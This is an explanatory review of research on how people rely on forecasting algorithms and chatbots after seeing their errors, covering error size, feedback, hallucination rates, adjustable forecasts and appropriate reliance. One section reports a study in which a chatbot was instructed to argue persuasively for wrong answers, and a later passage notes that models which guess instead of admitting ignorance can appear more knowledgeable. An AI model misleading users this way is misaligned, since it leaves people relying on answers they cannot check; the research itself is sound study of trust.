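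A third of the students in each group had no practice. Another third made ten practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were, and the rest did the same but also saw the algorithm's results on the same ten graphs. In the main tasks, students made a forecast, saw the algorithm's, and submitted a final answer. In one task they had to pick one of the two forecasts, and in the other they could submit any number. The table shows how far students moved towards the algorithm's forecast on average.

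| Algorithm and practice | Had to pick one forecast | Could submit any number |
|---|---|---|
| Good, no practice | 62% | 52% |
| Good, saw own results | 48% | 44% |
| Good, saw both sets of results | 55% | 48% |
| Poor, no practice | 48% | 47% |
| Poor, saw own results | 20% | 17% |
| Poor, saw both sets of results | 28% | 17% |

Without practice, students who could submit any number relied on the two algorithms about equally, although one had almost four times the average error of the other. They had been told the error rate but did not know how well they would do themselves. In practice, students missed by about 8%, which was worse than the good algorithm but much better than the poor one.

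Practice sharply reduced students' reliance on the poor algorithm, as it should have. It also reduced their reliance on the good one, even though they had just learned that it was more accurate than they were, but this drop was significant only when they had to pick one forecast. Tse and colleagues infer that students without practice underestimated how well they would do. For those who practiced, learning that they were fairly competent seems to have affected reliance more than learning that the good algorithm was better.

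Students still relied too much on the poor algorithm after practice. Among those who had seen only their own results, using the algorithm raised the average error in the pick-one task from 6.6% to 7.8%. An accurate warning about average error, together with evidence of their own skill, reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

The ten practice graphs also misrepresented the accuracy of both algorithms. The good one missed by 5.9% on them, compared with its stated average of 4.9%, and the poor one by only 10.1%, compared with 18.4%. When students had to pick one forecast, those who saw the poor algorithm's practice results gave it more weight than those who had only the stated average (28% against 20%). The researchers think this is because the practice results made the algorithm look better than it was, though the students could also compare the two sets of forecasts graph by graph. When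 students could submit any number, seeing the practice results made no difference.

The experiment varied average accuracy but not the pattern of errors, so it can't show whether a few very large errors accounted for the 18.4%. It also gave students no feedback during the main tasks. Tse and her co-authors suggest that overreliance on the poor algorithm might fade if people kept seeing its results.

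## Do people react the same way to errors by chatbots?

Most of the evidence on error patterns comes from numerical forecasts, so it may not apply to chatbots and other tools built on large language models. Someone who plans a picnic around a weather forecast finds out how many degrees off it was, but someone who asks a chatbot whether their lease allows subletting may never find out whether the answer was right. The answer has no number to compare with an outcome, a wrong answer can read as well as a right one, and the person probably asked because they didn't know.

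### What a large error means in text

Suppose a cook asks a chatbot how to prepare dried kidney beans. A flawed detail might be the wrong country of origin in otherwise good instructions. A false answer might be a cooking time that turns the beans to mush. A harmful answer might be that soaked beans are safe to eat without boiling, when raw kidney beans are poisonous.

These errors can be ranked by severity, but the differences in severity can't be measured. Nobody can say how many mistakes about a country of origin are as bad as one mistake that causes food poisoning, so a researcher can't give two chatbots the same mean absolute error and vary only the pattern, as Dietvorst did with his number machine. The researcher could fine participants ten cents for a flawed detail and a dollar for a false answer, but then participants might be responding only to the fines.

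It is also unclear what an exact answer from a chatbot would be, since two good answers to the cook can differ in length, wording and detail. Dietvorst thinks that with numbers, people mind the first unit of error most. If the same is true of chatbots, it is hard to say which flaw in a paragraph would count as that first unit.

The most serious error can also be the hardest to spot, because the harmful advice about beans might differ from the correct advice by only one word.

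### Paying for a tool that makes mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, avoided the problem of error size by making every output either right or wrong. They showed 577 US adults a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. For each of ten diagrams, participants saw a sketch of the intended result, the instructions and the tool's output, which the researchers had set in advance. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones, and then read a summary of how often the tool had failed.

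Participants then bid to use the tool themselves and earned 50 cents for each correct diagram. A computer drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, a risk-neutral person should bid what they expect to win. The middle column below shows that amount for someone who expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration.

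| Errors seen in ten tasks | Expected winnings | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. But the bids fell by only 6 cents from the top row to the bottom, while the expected winnings fell by 20 cents. Participants may have doubted their instructions would be as good as those in the demonstration. If they expected their instructions to work 60% of the time, that would explain the 27-cent bid after one error, but they should then have bid 15 cents after five errors, not 21. They may also have given some weight to what they already believed about AI tools, which would be sensible because ten diagrams is a small sample.

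Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show whether the first error costs a tool more than later ones.

Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference of about 1 cent before rounding, which could be due to chance. But the margin of error includes a penalty of about 3 cents, which is as much as participants lowered their bids for two additional errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against a modest one.

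Two other results suggest that easy errors did have some effect. Participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

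People may also have responded sensibly in a way the average bid doesn't show. Someone who watched the tool fail on the five simplest diagrams and succeed on the five most complex could bid less for simple tasks and more for complex ones. The paid tasks included two easier diagrams, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones, so these changes could cancel out in the average.

In the language-model experiment on blatant mistakes, by contrast, obvious errors discouraged people more than equally wrong but subtle ones, though people may have missed some of the subtle ones. The diagram experiment showed participants every error, whether the task was easy or hard, so the two results are compatible if much of the negative reaction comes from noticing a mistake at all.

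### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 problems from an international school maths test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but whether it solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found that problem.

Participants predicting ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as strongly as predictions about a randomly chosen person. They lowered their expectations more after learning that ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than after learning that it had failed a hard one, and raised them more after success on a hard problem than on an easy one. These inferences would have been good for a pupil but were wrong for ChatGPT. *Human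 Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar result from other researchers, in which people who had seen performance on one task could predict performance on another well for a human but poorly for a language model.

Dreyfuss and Raux then ran an experiment that comes close to varying the size of an error in text. They paired real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. In each pair, the users had asked the same question in different words, and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents rated the two answers as equally useless but thought one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other. The researchers illustrate the difference with a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are both unhelpful, but the first is at least about car seats.

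About 900 current or expecting parents saw either the more reasonable errors or the less reasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger among those who saw the less reasonable errors. In that group, 39% then chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% in the other group. About 6 people (1.3%) who saw the less reasonable errors went on to use the chatbot, compared with about 15 (3.3%) who saw the more reasonable ones, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

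People evidently don't treat all useless answers alike. But the experiment didn't include good answers with minor flaws, so it can't show whether the step from perfect to slightly wrong matters more than the step from wrong to absurd.

The parents also had to judge Dewey from its errors alone, although most of the chatbot's answers are useful. Participants in the diagram experiment saw the tool's successes and its overall error rate, which may be why the type of error made less difference to their bids.

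Judging AI by human standards can also make people rely on it too much. In another experiment, 117 people each chose 60 times whether a human or an AI should solve a maths problem, and learned after each choice whether their pick had solved it. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Participants seem to have assumed that anything so good at hard problems must also be better than humans at easy ones.

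### Wrong advice without correction

Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) often couldn't recognise an error, unlike those in the diagram and parenting experiments. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

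The chatbot argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, which was about a question the student had been unsure of, it always argued against the student's original answer. The researchers recorded whether the student switched. The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 other students in Experiment 2 did not.

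| Chatbot's accuracy in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 0% | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on the chatbot that had always been wrong, but most of them still followed it. The researchers estimated that students this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference.

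A third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up the right answer if the chatbot had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

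The students' opinions of the chatbot reflected its errors somewhat better than their decisions did. In Experiment 2, they rated from 1 to 7 how often it had been wrong. The average was 3.0 for the chatbot that was always right and 4.0 for each of the other two. Students who suspected that the chatbot was less accurate still followed it just as often.

Jones and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people received advice about the dates of historical events. Even without feedback, those participants learned to rely less on poor advisers. One possible reason is that a very bad guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, shows that the adviser doesn't know. A choice between two answers gives no such clue, and a chatbot can produce a plausible argument for either.

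People may overlook a chatbot's bad record even without persuasive text. Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer. Without feedback, they followed hints from the always-right and always-wrong assistants about equally often, at 19% and 16%. The format of the questions could therefore explain much of the failure to learn. Advice did have more influence when given in conversation, where it changed 42% of final answers overall, compared with 17% for hints.

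Jones and colleagues told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so it may have defended its errors better than an ordinary chatbot would. The conversations were also short, averaging just over a minute in Experiment 1, and people who use the same chatbot for months have more chances to notice its errors. The experiments varied how often the chatbot was wrong, but not how large its errors were.

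In a fourth experiment, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also helped the chatbots more than it helped the humans. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite, although the humans may just have made weaker arguments.

### Experts who can judge the answers

People who know the subject and soon learn the right answer do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked teammates from a pool of 16 AI systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

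On some questions, teams answered first and then saw two AI teammates' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. When a team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team did not adopt it 3.9% of the time. Teams switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

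That 1.7% is far below the rates at which Jones's students gave up correct answers, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1.7% is a share of all the questions that teams had first answered correctly, including those where neither AI suggested anything wrong. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

Agreement also led teams to reject correct answers. If a team's first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams were right only 52.3% of the time when they relied on the confidence scores to revise an answer. Players also tended to favour explanations that quoted the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer.

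On other questions, the AI teammates could interrupt and answer on their own. A wrong answer lost the team points and barred the whole team from answering that question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Teams based this delegation decision mainly on the AI's recent accuracy, and eight of the nine scored higher than they would have without muting.

Of the decisions to mute, 73% came later than the ideal moment and 18% came earlier. Many of the late decisions were unavoidable, because the ideal strategy assumes perfect knowledge of what the AI will do next, whereas real teams have to see some failures first. The early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions on average.

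In one early interruption, the AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. A conspicuous mistake might be expected to cause this kind of reaction, but this is a single anecdote, and the mistake also made the team lose its chance to answer.

A visible error can reduce trust even when it does no harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser or an AI assistant caught it. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

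Participants who had seen the error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. They did not trust the AI significantly more for having caught it. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment did not test how people react to AI errors. But it does separate seeing an error from suffering its consequences, unlike most experiments on large errors.

### How often current models guess

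A chatbot can also answer "I don't know". In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test measures both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognise gaps in that knowledge.

The company reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

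The rate varies widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November figures of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis puts the rate at 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model that guesses often can still be the most accurate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. So it answers about 12% of them wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

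Guessing may make a model look better to a user who can't check its answers. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one guesses wrong 59% of the time and the other 4%, and both otherwise decline to answer. The first gives about 12 wrong answers and the second about one. But the user sees the first model answer 92 questions and the second only 81, and may conclude that the first knows more.

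What users learn about a model may also soon be out of date. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis changed the test in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model guesses more. These rates don't measure severity, since a date that is wrong by a year and an invented legal precedent each count as one wrong answer.

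### Which forecasting results have been tested

Researchers have tested several findings from forecasting on language models, or on tools that participants believed were similar, with mixed results.

| Finding from forecasting and automation research | Evidence from chatbots and similar tools |
|---|---|
| More errors reduce reliance | Supported when people can see the errors (Anthis and colleagues) or receive feedback (Jones and colleagues) |
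| Obvious or surprising errors do extra damage | Supported for blatant mistakes and for unreasonable answers (Dreyfuss and Raux), but errors on easy diagrams did not significantly reduce bids |
| Experience with one task affects reliance on another | Supported by Biswas and colleagues' experiments and by the maths predictions |
| People are harder on algorithms than on humans | Not supported by the experiment on blatant mistakes or by the comparison of chatbots with human advisers |
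| Each further unit of error matters less | Not tested |
| With equal average error, more people choose a system that is sometimes exact | Not tested |
| People turn to human judgement as outcomes become less predictable | Not tested |
| People give rare errors too little weight after learning about them from experience | Not tested |

Diminishing sensitivity and the preference for a system that is sometimes exact are the two findings that matter most for choosing between frequent moderate errors and rare large ones, but neither has been tested with chatbots. Applying them to chatbots assumes people judge a flawed paragraph much as they judge a forecast that is off by 2 degrees.

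The findings also depend on people knowing about the errors. In Jones's study, students who got no feedback followed a chatbot that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had been right every time. If users can't tell 0% accuracy from 100%, they are unlikely to notice whether a chatbot makes many small errors or a few serious ones, so the pattern of error may have little effect on how much they rely on it.

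## Should models be built to make the errors people tolerate?

Developers usually fit forecasting models by minimising squared error, which accepts many small errors to avoid a few large ones. Dietvorst thinks many users would prefer the opposite trade-off. If so, a model that is exact more often could attract more users. A slightly worse model that people use can do more good than a better one they reject. He suspects that some apparent algorithm aversion is a dislike of how models trade small errors against large ones.

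In one of Dietvorst's examples, a model predicts that an American football team will win by 2.48 points. No team can win by 2.48, and wins by 3 are much more common than wins by 2, so a fan may prefer a forecast of 3. Dietvorst advises developers to find out how their own users feel about errors, for instance by asking them to rate misses of different sizes, instead of choosing squared error because it is the software default.

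Changing 2.48 to 3 reduces accuracy only slightly. Other ways of making a model exactly right more often can reduce it much more, so they are justified only if the extra users are worth the lost accuracy.

### The break-even point in Study 3d

In Study 3d, 51% of participants used the model that was off by 0 or 2, and 36% used the one that was always off by 1. Everyone else relied on their own forecasts. In the practice trials, these missed by an average of 1.80 in the first group and 1.74 in the second. The average error across each whole group is then:

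sometimes-exact model: 0.514 × 1 + 0.486 × 1.80 = 1.39

steady model: 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 1.74 = 1.47

The sometimes-exact model does better, but under the study's payment rule the difference is worth slightly less than one cent per person. The gain is small because only about 15 people in 100 changed their decision, and each of them avoided less than one unit of error.

This calculation assumes that people who declined to use the model made forecasts as accurate as the average participant's. If theirs were more accurate, the gain would be smaller. But it would disappear only if the extra users could have matched the model on their own, which hardly anyone did in the practice trials.

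Squared error gives a less favourable result. The sometimes-exact model's errors of 0 and 2 become 0 and 4, which average 2, while the steady model's errors still average 1. Each use of the sometimes-exact model therefore costs twice as much. Out of every 100 people, 36 would have used the steady model anyway, and each of them loses 1 by getting the other model instead. About 15.4 more people start using a model, and each replaces their own mean squared error, m, with 2. The sometimes-exact model is better overall only if

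15.4 × (m − 2) > 36,

which means that m must be above about 4.3.

Dietvorst doesn't report m. An average miss of 1.77 means m is at least 3.1, its value if every miss were the same size. If participants' errors followed a bell curve, m would be about 4.9.

| Measure, averaged over the whole group | Steady model | Sometimes-exact model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| Squared error, if m is 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
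| Squared error, if m is 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Given the margin of error on the difference in use, the break-even value of m could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 7.3, so Study 3d can't show which model is better for someone who judges by squared error.

The same reasoning works for any two models. Suppose a share *a* of people would use the more accurate model and a larger share *b* would use the more popular one, and the average losses per use are A and B. The popular model is better overall if people's own average loss is above

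B + (B − A) × a/(b − a).

The second term is the added error for people who would have used the accurate model anyway. If 90% of people already used the steady model and the sometimes-exact one would raise this to 95%, m would have to be above 20. The case for giving people the errors they prefer is therefore strongest when few people use the accurate model and people's own forecasts are poor.

If people chose the sometimes-exact model because they mistook its lucky guesses for skill, a developer who copied its design would attract users by misleading them.

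### When the harm grows faster than the error

A patient may not notice a drug dose that is 2% too high, but one ten times too high could kill them. In cases like this, average error can greatly understate the harm done by a model that makes rare large errors.

Suppose two models forecast how high a river will rise. One is 10 centimetres off in every flood. The other is exact nine times out of ten and 1 metre too low the tenth time, so its average error is also 10 centimetres. Towns build temporary barriers 30 centimetres above the forecast. Water never tops the barriers built using the first model, but it tops those built using the second in one flood out of ten. If 36% of towns would use the first model and 51% the second, as in Study 3d, and the rest relied on their own forecasts, the second model would prevent more flooding only if water topped the barriers based on towns' own forecasts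 in more than a third of floods.

The people who choose a model may not be the ones its errors hurt. An official who likes exact forecasts would be pleased with the second model's forecasts for nine floods out of ten, but its error on the tenth would hurt the residents. In Study 3d, by contrast, participants risked only their own bonuses.

Dietvorst says it is unclear which penalty function a model should use when a person's wish for exact forecasts conflicts with their other goals, such as money or safety.

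His suggestion that people may feel differently about error when they set a policy for many forecasts also applies here. A developer sees a model's performance over thousands of forecasts, while a user may care only whether today's forecast is good. A hospital's purchasing committee could therefore sensibly reject a model that most of its doctors would choose for their next patient.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

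Developers may be able to attract users without changing a model's errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people make small changes to a model's forecasts. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test. They knew that the model missed by 17.5 percentile points on average. Among those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points.

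A second study, with 816 people online, varied the limit. When participants could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 points, 71% chose to use it. The share was also 71% with a 5-point limit and 68% with a 2-point limit, but 47% when no adjustment was allowed. People evidently wanted some control but did not need much. Those with the 2-point limit moved the forecasts by an average of 1.33 points. Even if every change had been in the wrong direction, this would have added little to the error of a model that was already off by 17.5 points. All three groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than the group that couldn't, because more of them used it.

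In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a new task. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Demand ranged from 0 to 1,000 bikes, and participants knew that the model was off by 80 bikes on average.

| Task | Used the model when they couldn't adjust it | Used it when they could make limited adjustments |
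|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% |
| Test scores, online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Airline passengers by state, online | 47% | 75% |
| Bike rentals, online | 51% | 74% |

The airline results come from an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

In the bike study, the average error was 128 for people who could not adjust the model, 110 for those who could adjust it by up to 50 bikes, and 100 for those who saw every forecast and could change it freely. All three groups did worse than the model's stated average error of 80, but 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

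Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. This made little difference, as 64% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The researchers estimate they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

A 2023 replication by Cheng and Chouldechova, also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, only partly confirmed the benefit of giving people control over a model's output. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate human. Letting people adjust the recommendations increased the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made the final decisions less accurate.

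The difference in accuracy may come from what people would have used instead. In the 2018 studies, people who rejected the model relied on their own less accurate forecasts, so getting them to use the model improved accuracy even if their adjustments made its forecasts slightly worse. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who switched to the algorithm would otherwise have used an equally accurate human, so switching did not make up for the accuracy their adjustments lost.

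### Can adjustments fix large errors?

Small adjustments correct frequent moderate errors better than rare large ones. A user who could move a temperature forecast by 2 degrees could in principle correct all of the steady forecaster's errors, but could only reduce the mostly exact forecaster's occasional 20-degree miss to 18 degrees.

Letting people completely overrule a few forecasts seems better suited to rare large errors. In the airline task, some participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. Of these, 77% chose to use the model, but their average error was about the same as that of people who couldn't change anything. They made larger changes than people who were limited to 5 places, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

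Sele and Chugunova found that participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. The option to override a recommendation can protect people from a rare large error only if they use it when that error occurs.

A limit on adjustments can help by keeping people's forecasts close to those of a good model. In the third study of the 2018 paper, participants made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 points missed by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who chose to work alone. Part of this difference could reflect who chose each method. But the researchers had randomly assigned which type of adjustment participants were offered,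 and the groups offered limited adjustment did better as a whole than those offered free adjustment.

Experience with adjusting the model also made people more willing to use it unchanged. After the first round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose this option, compared with 12% of those who had not. The earlier draft reports that people with no control became less satisfied with their method after learning how large its errors were, while those with some control did not. Control may therefore help keep users after errors as well as attract them, although the study covered only 20 forecasts.

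### Giving a range

A forecaster can also be right more often by giving a range. In *How Should Time Estimates be Structured to Increase Consumer Satisfaction?*, Hu, Gaertig and Dietvorst (2021) showed people 20 simulated food deliveries. The delivery times followed a bell curve with an average of 45 minutes and a standard deviation of 8 minutes. Some participants saw an estimate of "45 minutes" each time, and others saw a range around that number. Both groups then rated the app on five seven-point scales, including usefulness, accuracy and trust.

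| Estimate | Share of deliveries inside it | Average rating, first study (698 people) | Average rating, second study (599 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | About 5%, to the nearest minute | 4.81 | 4.62 |
| 40–50 minutes | 50% | 5.32 | Not tested |
| 35–55 minutes | 80% | 5.37 | 5.31 |
| 15–75 minutes | 99% | Not tested | 4.32 |

The estimates all had the same midpoint, so the underlying forecast was equally accurate in every case. People preferred the moderate ranges to the single number, but they liked the hour-long range least, even though it was almost always right. They evidently wanted an estimate to be informative as well as correct.

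Ranges also change what people expect. According to Chicago Booth's *Late Deliveries Annoy Customers . . . but Don't Have To*, participants who saw a moderate range were less likely to call a late delivery "unexpectedly late". They also preferred a range of 35–55 minutes to a cautious estimate of 55 minutes, so they didn't like ranges only because food arrived early.

*How Should Time Estimates Be Structured to Increase Customer Satisfaction?* (2025) reports eight experiments with more than 5,300 people. In one, participants had a financial reason to choose well and still preferred models that gave ranges. Most of the evidence concerns satisfaction, though, and someone can like an app's estimates without relying on them to plan an evening.

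Ranges work best for frequent moderate errors. The steady forecaster could give a range of 2 degrees either side of each forecast and always be right. The mostly exact forecaster would need 20 degrees either side to cover its one bad day, which would make the other nine forecasts useless. A range helps with rare large errors only if the model can identify the doubtful days in advance and widen the range just for them.

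### Showing people the record

Showing people that the model is more accurate than they are, perhaps the simplest approach, was not enough in Study 3d or in the 2015 studies, where many participants rejected a model after watching it outperform them.

A record may still help people reject a bad system, as feedback did in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues. If a model makes rare large errors, the record also has to be long enough to include some of them, or it will make the model look better than it is.

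Another approach is to change how people think about the errors. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,167 participants and real payments, in which people used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label. This supports the idea that people forgive errors more easily if they expect improvement. But the label would mislead people about a model that doesn't improve, and it could lead them to overlook a permanent fault.

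### More reliance or better reliance?

All of these methods aim to make people use a model more, which helps only if the model is better than the alternative. *Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe two failures, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). For numerical forecasts, appropriate reliance means using the model when its forecast is likely to be closer than the person's, and not otherwise.

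In Study 3d, almost everyone should have used either model, so relying on the models more was an improvement. But an attractive error pattern can also lead people to rely on a bad model. Suppose a shop manager's sales forecasts miss by 1 unit half the time and by 2 the other half, for an average error of 1.5. A model is exact half the time and off by 4 otherwise, for an average error of 2. If the manager's α is 0.47, the value that matched the petal ratings, the model's average penalty is 0.96 and the manager's own is 1.19, so the manager would hand the forecasts to the model even though its average error is larger.

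More use can also be harmful in practice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. Once they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. When no money was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so a developer who measured only how often people used the AI would have wrongly judged it a success.

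A measure of appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that combined several types of input gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only its overall advice responded appropriately in 61.8% of cases. This rose to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The added information made people follow the AI more often, which raised the score because most of the advice was right, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed every piece of advice would have scored 75%.

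The ability to tell good advice from bad is more useful when errors are rare and large. Suppose a user's own temperature forecasts miss by 5 degrees on average. They should follow the steady forecaster every day, because it is always off by just 2. With the mostly exact forecaster, they would do best to accept the nine exact forecasts and replace the tenth with their own, cutting the average error from 2 degrees to 0.5.

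People may not be selective enough to get this benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice across all displays. At those rates, the user's average error with the mostly exact forecaster would rise to about 2.7 degrees, because they would replace too many exact forecasts with their own. They would do better to follow every forecast, including the one that is 20 degrees off, unless the forecaster could flag the doubtful days.
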